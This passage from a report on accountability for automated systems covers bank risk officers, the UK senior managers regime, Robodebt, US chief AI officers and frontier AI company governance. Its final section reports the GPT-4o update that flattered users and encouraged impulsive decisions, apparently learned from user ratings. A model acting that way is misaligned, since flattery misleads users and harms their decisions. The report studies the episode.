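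Groups that scored higher on the index before the financial crisis had lower tail risk during it, and fewer of their loans went bad. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was followed by lower tail risk and higher profits in the next. An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, found that groups with higher scores had also held fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis. That finding is the most relevant here because it concerns what the banks did, not only their results.

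In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid compared banks by who their risk officer reported to. They started with 372 American banks and collected details about risk officers for a smaller group. They measured each bank's return on its shareholders' capital, and the gain or loss of an investor who held its shares through the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

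Having the risk officer report directly to the board could help because a chief executive who wants the bank to grow may soften a warning before passing it on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board has formal authority either way, but it gains real authority only if it learns what the risk officer knows. Direct reporting was not enough at TSB, where the risk officer's report reached the board six months before the failure.

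### Why the correlation may mislead

Neither team could assign risk officers to banks at random. A cautious bank may promote its risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, in which case its caution explains both. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 cautious banks each lose 20% of their value in a crisis and 50 bold banks each lose 40%, whoever the risk officer reports to. If the risk officer reports to the board at 40 of the cautious banks and ten of the bold ones, the banks with that reporting line lose 24% on average and the others lose 36%, even though the reporting line has no effect.

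| Risk officer reports to | Cautious banks | Bold banks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 40 | 10 | 24% |
| Someone else | 10 | 40 | 36% |

The 12-point gap comes entirely from the banks' characters. A bold bank that changed its reporting line would still lose 40%.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each banking group with itself in other years, which removes the effect of lasting differences in character between groups. This does not help if something else changed at the same time, such as when a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and cuts risky lending in the same year. Bias can also make rank look less useful than it is, because a bank that has taken on more risk may respond by giving its risk officer more power.

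Even if the effect is real, the index does not isolate the effect of rank, because it also includes how experienced and active the risk committee is. An experienced, active committee brings more understanding and time to oversight. An organisation that only gave its head of AI risk a more senior title would copy just part of what the stronger banks had. Banks' risk officers also use measures of risk that lenders have refined over decades, such as the share of borrowers who fall behind on payments. Few comparable measures exist for AI agents.

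### Which senior manager answers for AI

The regime has no separate role for AI. In larger firms, each senior manager answers for the AI used in the area they run, according to *FCA and PRA AI update* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024). Addleshaw Goddard reported in 2026 that the regulators had told MPs they still saw no need for a dedicated role. The head of operations normally answers for technology, and the chief risk officer for the framework of controls. If an AI tool handles complaints badly, the executive in charge of complaints could also have to answer for it. Addleshaw Goddard doubts that any of them could escape responsibility by blaming the others.

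This arrangement makes someone responsible who knows what a good decision about a complaint looks like. A single AI manager would understand the technology better but might know little about complaints, mortgages or fraud, and would have to supervise tools across the whole bank. But the present arrangement also divides responsibility for one tool among several people. A head of complaints who cannot judge the model and a head of operations who cannot judge its decisions might each rely on the other. A bank could reduce that risk by having the two review the tool together and recording which of them is responsible for switching it off if necessary.

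In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Select Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need to avoid blame for harm AI causes. The committee also wanted regulators to test how the financial system would cope with an AI-driven shock. Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were making similar requests.

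TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that some of the trade body's members favoured worked examples that would not bind firms. Others wanted the FCA to clarify its rules only where there was evidence of a problem.

### What counts as a reasonable step

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the difficulty with the example of a manager who approves an AI tool after a successful trial. Advisers have warned her that the tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and her firm has put imperfect safeguards in place. The tool cuts the time customers wait for a decision from a month to two days. In 95% of cases the decision is the same as before, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the question open.

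The answer might depend on how she introduced the tool. Suppose it decides 2,000 cases a month and the failures come to light after three months. If she released it to everyone at once, about 300 customers would suffer serious harm. If she began with a tenth of the cases, about 30 would. The tool is equally unreliable either way, but by starting small she limited in advance the harm it could do before anyone noticed. A regulator that treated staged release as a reasonable step would give other managers a motive to use it.

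In July 2026 the FCA published *The Mills Review*, a report on AI in consumer finance that it had commissioned from Sheldon Mills. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) ranks AI systems by autonomy. According to a summary by Simmons & Simmons, the senior managers regime comes under strain as systems become more autonomous. One difficult case is an AI system that acts within set boundaries while people monitor it. It is probably clear who is accountable, but that person may struggle to exercise meaningful control or to prove that they did. Mills accepts that the FCA may sometimes be unable to identify anyone responsible for an AI system's decision.

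The review nevertheless does not propose a new model of accountability, and no respondent argued for one. Those of its seven recommendations that cover the regime would leave it unchanged and clarify how it applies to autonomous AI, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. Mills also values the regime because it discourages firms from treating fines as a cost of growth. That benefit concerns firms' motives, but the strain he describes comes from a shortage of information and control. Clearer rules would help managers know what to aim for, but managers would still need tools to check an AI system's work.

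### The October examples and their critics

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. The examples come from its supervision of firms, discussions with the industry and schemes that let firms try out AI under its oversight, according to the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026). They cover customer treatment, governance and accountability, and the ability to keep services running. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

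David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The criticism matters because firms may face penalties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that the FCA had found failings at more than 200 companies, and that lawyers expected closer supervision and enforcement.

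Examples leave room for judgement, so they cannot settle a case like the tool that fails 5% of customers. A vague standard may lead managers to avoid useful AI, as the Treasury committee heard, or to collect paperwork in case a regulator asks. But a precise checklist can be met on paper alone. Some English hospitals met a requirement for safety documents by copying another hospital's. An expectation about results would be harder to meet this way. For instance, the FCA could ask a senior manager to show that staff had switched off an AI tool in a drill and carried on serving customers without it.

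In November the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The regulator reminded firms that their duties remain with the business and its senior managers when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A firm therefore cannot blame its software, but the reminder does not specify how closely a manager should watch an agent that acts thousands of times a day.

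### A lighter regime

MPs and lawyers asked for more detail about AI while the government was trying to reduce the regime's paperwork. Since April 2026, firms have had up to six months to tell regulators about changes to a statement of responsibilities, and need only send the latest version. If one executive hands a lending tool to another in January, the regulator's copy may list the wrong person until July. The firm must still keep its own full record, so its staff should know who is responsible.

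A bill introduced in May 2026 would go further. It would remove the legal requirement for statements of responsibilities and let regulators decide when firms need them. For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of waiting for approval. The bill would also repeal the legal duty to train staff on the conduct rules. Simmons & Simmons expected it to become law by the end of 2026 but warned that political changes could delay it.

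The bill would keep the regulators' power to make conduct rules, including the kind that Abarca broke, and regulators could restore much of the rest in their own rulebooks. The bill need not weaken anyone's motive. The greater risk is that managers may understand less, because approval lets a regulator check whether a candidate is competent before they take charge. Simmons & Simmons suggest notification rather than approval for a catch-all role called "other overall responsibility", which Abarca held. The head of operations is now normally responsible for technology instead, so the effect depends largely on which roles the regulators choose.

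### The six conditions

A senior manager in a British bank has more authority than any other named owner discussed so far except Knight's chief executive, and usually has months to use it. Abarca could delay the move to the new platform, and did so once. TSB could still postpone the move right up to the weekend it took place, although it had given up its long-term alternative on 12 April. Going back to the old system was practically impossible once the data had moved, so the bank had to make any decision to stop before customers could notice anything wrong.

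Senior managers get information from subordinates and suppliers, who tend to report that things are going well. With AI, even a persistent manager may be unable to check those reports. A supplier may keep the workings of its model secret, and Addleshaw Goddard considers a detailed examination unrealistic in some cases. The Treasury committee also heard that some senior managers struggled to assess the risks of AI tools because the tools were so complex and opaque.

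The regime helps mainly by giving executives a personal reason to question a supplier's assurances before a system goes live, and the Australian evidence suggests that many executives respond. Once a system is running, practice can help them act in time. A group of firms that advises the FCA on cyber security says that senior managers can handle a real incident with more confidence if they have rehearsed one and tested who makes which decisions.

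## Robodebt: senior officials and an unlawful automated system

Government ministers and department heads have more authority over their systems than bank executives do, because they can stop a programme or ask Parliament to change the law behind it. In Australia, such officials oversaw an automated scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019 and wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing the government money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

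Robodebt's software applied a simple rule that officials had chosen, and did not use machine learning. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* points out that systems like this raise many of the same concerns about error and accountability as AI does.

### How averaging created debts

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, calculated many of them from what a person earned each fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread that total evenly over the period and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the software used the average to calculate a debt.

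Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (The amounts are invented, and the real rules were more complicated.) A casual warehouse worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She has no work in the other half and correctly receives the full benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

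| Each fortnight without work | Actual | According to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $75 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the software finds a debt of $5,525, and she owes nothing.

The rule worked for people with steady earnings, but with irregular earnings it could also miss real debts. If the worker had claimed all year and hidden the $300 she earned every second fortnight, Centrelink would have overpaid her $975. The software would have found no debt, because her average of $150 a fortnight was within the allowance.

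Averaging was unlawful because the benefit depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and an average could not prove that. Before Robodebt, staff usually checked a discrepancy with the employer. Automation let Centrelink increase its caseload from about 20,000 discrepancies a year to about 20,000 a week at the peak, far more than its staff could have checked with employers.

The sums were large for people on low incomes. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that Centrelink twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz, who later led a class action, for more than $14,000. Felicity de Somerville told Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) that Centrelink had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning. Some people went without food, and some died by suicide.

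### What ministers and department heads knew

Two departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. Human Services ran Centrelink and proposed the scheme, while Social Services was in charge of benefits law. The Royal Commission's report traces how legal warnings reached senior people and what they did next.

| Date | Warning or advice | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advise that averaging does not fit the law | Human Services carries on with the proposal |
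| February 2015 | A briefing tells the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, that the scheme would need new legislation | He has the proposal developed |
| Early 2015 | Papers for Cabinet state that no legislation is needed and do not mention averaging | Ministers approve the scheme |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | Human Services does not appeal and keeps averaging |
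| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises that averaging is unlawful | Social Services leaves the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General reaches the same conclusion | Human Services stops about eight weeks later |

The most important of these steps is the change between February and the Cabinet papers. The Royal Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the papers were misleading and stayed silent because the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. She had told the Commission that her silence was an oversight. The Commission also found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the scheme no longer needed legislation. Morrison rejected the finding and argued that he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice.

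After the scheme began, officials could lose a case without having to change anything. Carney's tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so a ruling in favour of one person did not help others. An appeal would have led to a published decision, but Human Services did not appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in 2017, but a senior official misled it about the scheme. Meanwhile, Human Services hired the consultants PwC to help with operational problems, but fixing problems such as unclear letters or a confusing website could not make averaging lawful.

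The Royal Commission listed the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. Owens and colleagues' idea of strategic ignorance fits part of this record, because an official who leaves legal advice in draft can still describe the legal question as unsettled.

### The court case and the Solicitor-General's opinion

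Two women represented by a public legal aid service sued the government in 2019. Madeleine Masterton sued first. Centrelink then recalculated her debt as zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. The second woman, Deanna Amato, had lost a tax refund to the scheme.

While preparing for Masterton's case, government lawyers advised that the debts were probably unlawful. Human Services then asked the Solicitor-General, Stephen Donaghue, for an opinion. His legal advice carries more weight within government than any department's. He concluded in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on averaging alone. Eight days later it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring that Amato's debt was not valid.

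Donaghue's conclusion was close to the one Social Services' lawyers had reached almost five years earlier. It had more effect because officials could not easily treat it as a draft or seek a more convenient answer elsewhere, and because a court was about to examine the same question in public. Senior decision-makers ended Robodebt, but only after people outside the government had forced them to address whether it was lawful. The department's treatment of Masterton's debt suggests how a single case can fail to force that decision. Centrelink could have kept averaging for everyone else if it had been able to cancel the debt of each person who sued.

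### Findings, penalties and compensation

In 2024 an inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. The commission named Campbell and Renée Leon, who headed Human Services when the scheme ended. Leon replied that she had sought definitive advice and stopped the scheme once she had it. Campbell and Leon had already left the public service, which limited the available penalties.

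The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC at first declined to investigate because the Royal Commission had already fully explored their conduct and the NACC could not impose sanctions. It reconsidered after its inspector found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

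The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* reported that he was in charge of "business integrity" at Human Services and knew of Social Services' 2014 advice. Serena Wilson, of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison.

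The two inquiries asked different questions about Morrison. The NACC was deciding whether he had acted corruptly, whereas the Royal Commission asked whether he had met his duty as a minister. The NACC attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. Someone can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Thompson's test for blame is closer to the Royal Commission's, since it does not excuse people for not knowing what they should have known.

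Withnell and Wilson will not face prosecution. The NACC judged that it did not have enough admissible evidence, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions it obtained from them with its investigative powers.

Taxpayers have paid most of the bill. From 2020 the government refunded more than $700 million of debts. In November 2020 it agreed to pay another $112 million in a settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2021. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), a judge approved a further $475 million in June 2026 for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, which brought the scheme's cost to more than $2.4 billion. That is well above the savings officials had promised. The government expected to pay the 2026 settlement before the end of that year.

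### The six conditions

For more than four years, Robodebt's senior officials had the authority and the technical means to stop the letters on any day.

Social Services' lawyers understood the legal problem before the scheme began, but the proposal that Cabinet approved left it out. Giving the decision to more senior people did not help, because they depended on papers written by officials who wanted the scheme approved. TSB's board had a similar problem with its supplier's letter, although in that case nobody set out to mislead the board.

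Nobody needed technical expertise to understand the fault. A minister could have asked staff to check a random sample of averaged debts against payslips. If half of the debts were wrong, a sample of ten would have had only about a one in a thousand chance of showing no errors. The check would have given ministers a good reason to ask whether the scheme was lawful, though it would not have settled that question.

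Motive was the weakest condition. The budget already counted on the savings, so an official who established that averaging was unlawful would have created a gap of more than $1 billion. Withnell was an identifiable manager responsible for the area, and he misled the people who were supposed to check the proposal, which suggests that a named owner would not have solved the problem.

A technical limit could have stopped the false debts, such as a block on issuing debt notices without evidence of earnings for each fortnight. But that limit would also have removed most of the savings, so the officials who would have had to approve it had a strong reason not to.

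### Accountable officials and owners in Australia

Since Robodebt, Australia has introduced named roles for government AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* describes two of them. An accountable official, who might be a chief information officer, is responsible for how an agency carries out the government's AI policy. An accountable use case owner is responsible for one application of AI, such as a tool that sorts claims. An earlier version, the *Standard for accountable officials*, did not make officials responsible for particular uses, so the owners add that responsibility.

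The owner must register the use, assess its possible effects, and monitor it. The agency can split the role between business and technical staff, and owners can delegate their tasks. Splitting the role could bring together people who understand the policy and people who understand the software, but it could also make it hard to hold any one person responsible.

Under the strictest rule, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, an agency must finish the impact assessment and apply any agreed measures to reduce the risks before it starts using a system. A board or senior executive must govern each high-risk use, and the agency must review it at least once a year. The agency must also report it to the Digital Transformation Agency, but the standard says this is "not intended to prevent" its adoption. A new AI Review Committee can examine high-risk uses, but its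 advice is not binding.

These rules might not cover another Robodebt. The policy uses the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs (Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation*). Software that divides annual income by 26 would probably fall outside that definition and so would not need an owner. Even for systems the policy covers, the register's minimum fields include the owner's name and the level of risk but not the law that permits the system's decisions.

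Guidance for officials who commission new laws addresses the legal problem more directly. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) states that an automated system needs express authority in legislation to make an administrative decision. It tells officials to consult the Attorney-General's Department early if a proposed law would involve such decisions. But Robodebt's promoters told Cabinet that they needed no new law, so a similar proposal today might never reach the people who apply this guidance.

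The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The government accepted both but had implemented neither by September 2026, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to do so, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on its own framework. By contrast, the NACC reported that the government had carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. So far the reforms have done more to change how officials report to one another than to limit what automated systems can do.

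### Evidence from Australian agencies

It is too early to judge the effect of use case owners. The updated policy took effect on 15 December 2025 and gave agencies 12 months to appoint them. Agencies have until 30 April 2027 to apply the rules to systems they already had. In January 2026, the Department of Social Services' *AI Transparency Statement* (2026) listed this work as in development, with a target date of 1 December.

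Chief AI officers are meant to promote the use of AI, while separate accountable officials remain responsible for governance. By 22 May 2026, 37 of the 104 agencies that had to appoint a chief AI officer by the end of June had done so, according to the Department of Finance's *Estimates Brief* (2026). That figure does not measure whether any system works differently.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* found that Social Services was tracking 93 cases in which it might not be following the law. They included automated advance payments that the legislation does not permit, and some of the department's legal problems had been known for several years. An unlawful advance is much less harmful than a false debt, but the department that received the 2014 warning about averaging was still responsible for automation without a legal basis.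 However, it was now recording such problems and had resolved some of them. In one case, about how it divided people's income between payment periods, Parliament resolved the breach by changing the law.

The same auditors found that every large agency the government requires to publish a statement about AI had done so, but the statements did not describe the agencies' use of AI clearly or consistently. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the information commissioner found that of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed on their websites that they did so, and none had published its policy for using the technology.

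Registers can also be incomplete. A 2026 audit in New South Wales examined ten agencies that use a lot of AI. IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run* reported that all ten had a register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. The audit also described the state's use of cameras with AI to detect drivers without seatbelts. At least three people review each possible offence before the state issues a fine, which is feasible partly because the software discards most images. Robodebt's software, by comparison, could issue a debt when the person had simply failed to reply.

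From November 2025, trained assessors in Australia's aged-care system collected information about older people, and an automated tool used it to decide how much support each person would get. The assessors had the understanding and direct information that Robodebt's ministers lacked, but they could not override the tool's result, even if they thought it was wrong. By mid-2026 the health department had received 834 requests to review the tool's decisions, iTnews reported. Some people whose health had declined had been given less support.

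The government later agreed to let people correct results that were clearly wrong. Chaney attributed this to complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and objected that the change applied only to aged care. As with Robodebt, pressure from outside the department seems to have done more to correct the system than the officials in charge of it did. But complaints reveal faults only after people have suffered from a decision and found the energy to challenge it.

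### Chief AI officers in the United States

The United States gives a senior official in each agency more direct power over AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to have a chief AI officer. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* explains that the memorandum also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them for harm, train their operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems.

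A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system if the safeguard would seriously obstruct a critical operation. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. An identifiable person can therefore be questioned about an exception. But the officer is also supposed to promote AI, and a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". An officer whose success depends on adoption has a reason to grant waivers. Australia's separate roles avoid some of this conflict, unless an agency gives both to the same person.

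After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and examined their inventories, the lists of AI uses they must publish. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the results varied widely.

| Agency | Reported result | Did a system change? |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development | Four did; the other 90 entries are paperwork |
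| State | Retired one high-impact use after a pilot | Yes, but a spokesperson said that no AI use had been decommissioned |
| Labor | Paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards | Unclear, since it named none |
| NASA | Removed uses that did not meet the requirements | Yes, according to the agency |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact | No, only the label |
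| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | No, only the label |

The best evidence that the deadline constrained systems comes from Veterans Affairs, where four of 94 uses went out of service or back to development, though the safeguards may not have been the reason. Its completed fields for tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations do not show whether the tools became more accurate or staff began to catch more mistakes. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed an independent review.

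An agency that reclassifies a general office assistant such as Copilot may be correcting an overly cautious label, since the tool may not be the main basis for any important decision. But the agency that chooses the label is also the one that would have to do the extra work. *OMB memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports August 2026 advice from the government's personnel office that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably does not count as high-impact. A tool that ranks applicants can strongly influence who gets an interview, even if a manager makes the final choice, and automation bias makes that more likely.

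Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, had neither replied to FedScoop nor published an updated inventory at the time. Homeland Security's AI uses include an app that identifies people from photographs during law enforcement operations, so the lack of an updated entry for it mattered more than a missing entry for an office assistant would.

FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use, for a document search tool that it does not class as high-impact. So few waivers could mean that agencies were meeting the requirements, or that they had found it easier to change a label or miss the deadline. Homeland Security has since given one official, its chief AI officer, a much broader power to waive any requirement in its October 2026 directive, including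 bans on particular uses, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*.

Agencies also need staff to carry out the checks. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). A chief AI officer without enough staff can stop a system, waive a safeguard, or rely on reviewers who do not have time to review. Only stopping the system would certainly change what it does.

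## Frontier AI companies: responsible officers, boards and outside assessors

A government agency that buys an AI model can switch it off, but usually has to ask the supplier to change how it works. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three can retrain a model, restrict it, delay its release or stop training it, and each has a written policy on who makes those decisions. They also compete to release better models quickly, so the people who can stop a model have strong reasons to let it go ahead.

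### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

A designated staff member, the responsible scaling officer, carries out Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models that the policy covers, reviews major contracts, and checks whether the work has enough resources.

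Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a report on the risks of its models. The officer and the chief executive decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect some of Anthropic's directors.

The board and the trust must approve a report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. A company under commercial pressure could justify almost any release by arguing that it adds little risk, so it is sensible to require more approval in these cases. For other decisions, the board and the trust can only question what the two executives have already decided.

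The approval procedure does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, and receives some staff reports about breaches. If a report concerns the officer, staff can send it to a board member. The policy does not require the officer to be independent of the research. Jared Kaplan was already Anthropic's chief science officer when the company gave him the job in October 2024.

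The policy also leaves more to the two executives' judgement than it once did. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to do this regardless of its competitors. It argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. It still commits to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

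A fixed commitment to pause gave the officer a rule to cite when colleagues wanted to go ahead. Now the officer has to win an argument about competitors, though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would not make the world safer. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The board must approve every change, so it has more say over the rules than over any particular model.

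### Committees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. A model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

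When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the board committee could require safeguards or halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, discussed this power with the Associated Press the following month but would not say whether the committee had ever used it.

At Google DeepMind, a committee called the Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026). If a model reaches a capability level that the company considers critical, staff must also write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind (2025) said in February 2025 that a governance body must then approve general release. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

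A committee has more control if it must approve a decision beforehand than if it is only notified afterwards. But outsiders have no obvious person to question if the committee gets it wrong. Google DeepMind added a governance section to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. One analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

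### What the EU code and California's law require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security covers systemic risks, such as a model that helps people build weapons or escapes human control. Signatories must define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the company, and the code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

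- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not run the research or products that create the risks.
- Internal auditors or someone similar assure the board that the process is adequate.

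Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code therefore addresses several of the things a named owner needs, including independence from the work being checked. A company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. The European Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models was due to begin in August 2026.

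California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is less specific about roles and does not require a responsible officer. Most of its duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance and how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. These companies must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must pass those concerns to officers and directors every quarter.

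OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility to legal entities without naming a person. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. They may be in much the same position as the fund directors whom Cullen and Brennan interviewed, because an Irish subsidiary probably has little influence over how its parent trains a model in California.

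### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a company controlled by a nonprofit, and nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss him.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. The company could not have kept developing its models without them. On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The directors had formal authority over the chief executive, but staff and investors had enough power to make them reverse their decision.

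The directors had also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter. If so, the board had no chance to delay it.

The crisis is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a model. OpenAI reported in March 2024 that the law firm reviewing the events attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust rather than to concern about product safety. ChatGPT kept running throughout. Employees who would resign to save a popular chief executive might accept a month's delay to a release, so the committee's present power to halt a release could be easier to use than the power to dismiss Altman was. But directors who halt a release will still depend on the same staff and investors, and they know what happened to the directors who dismissed Altman.

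### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later OpenAI published its account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to that account, the update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed this, and it released the update because of the positive results. It later called that decision "the wrong call". One likely cause of the flattery was that the company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement.

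By 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company therefore had the authority and the technical means to withdraw the update quickly. Before the release, though, the people with the best information could not block it, and the decision-makers had figures that supported going ahead.

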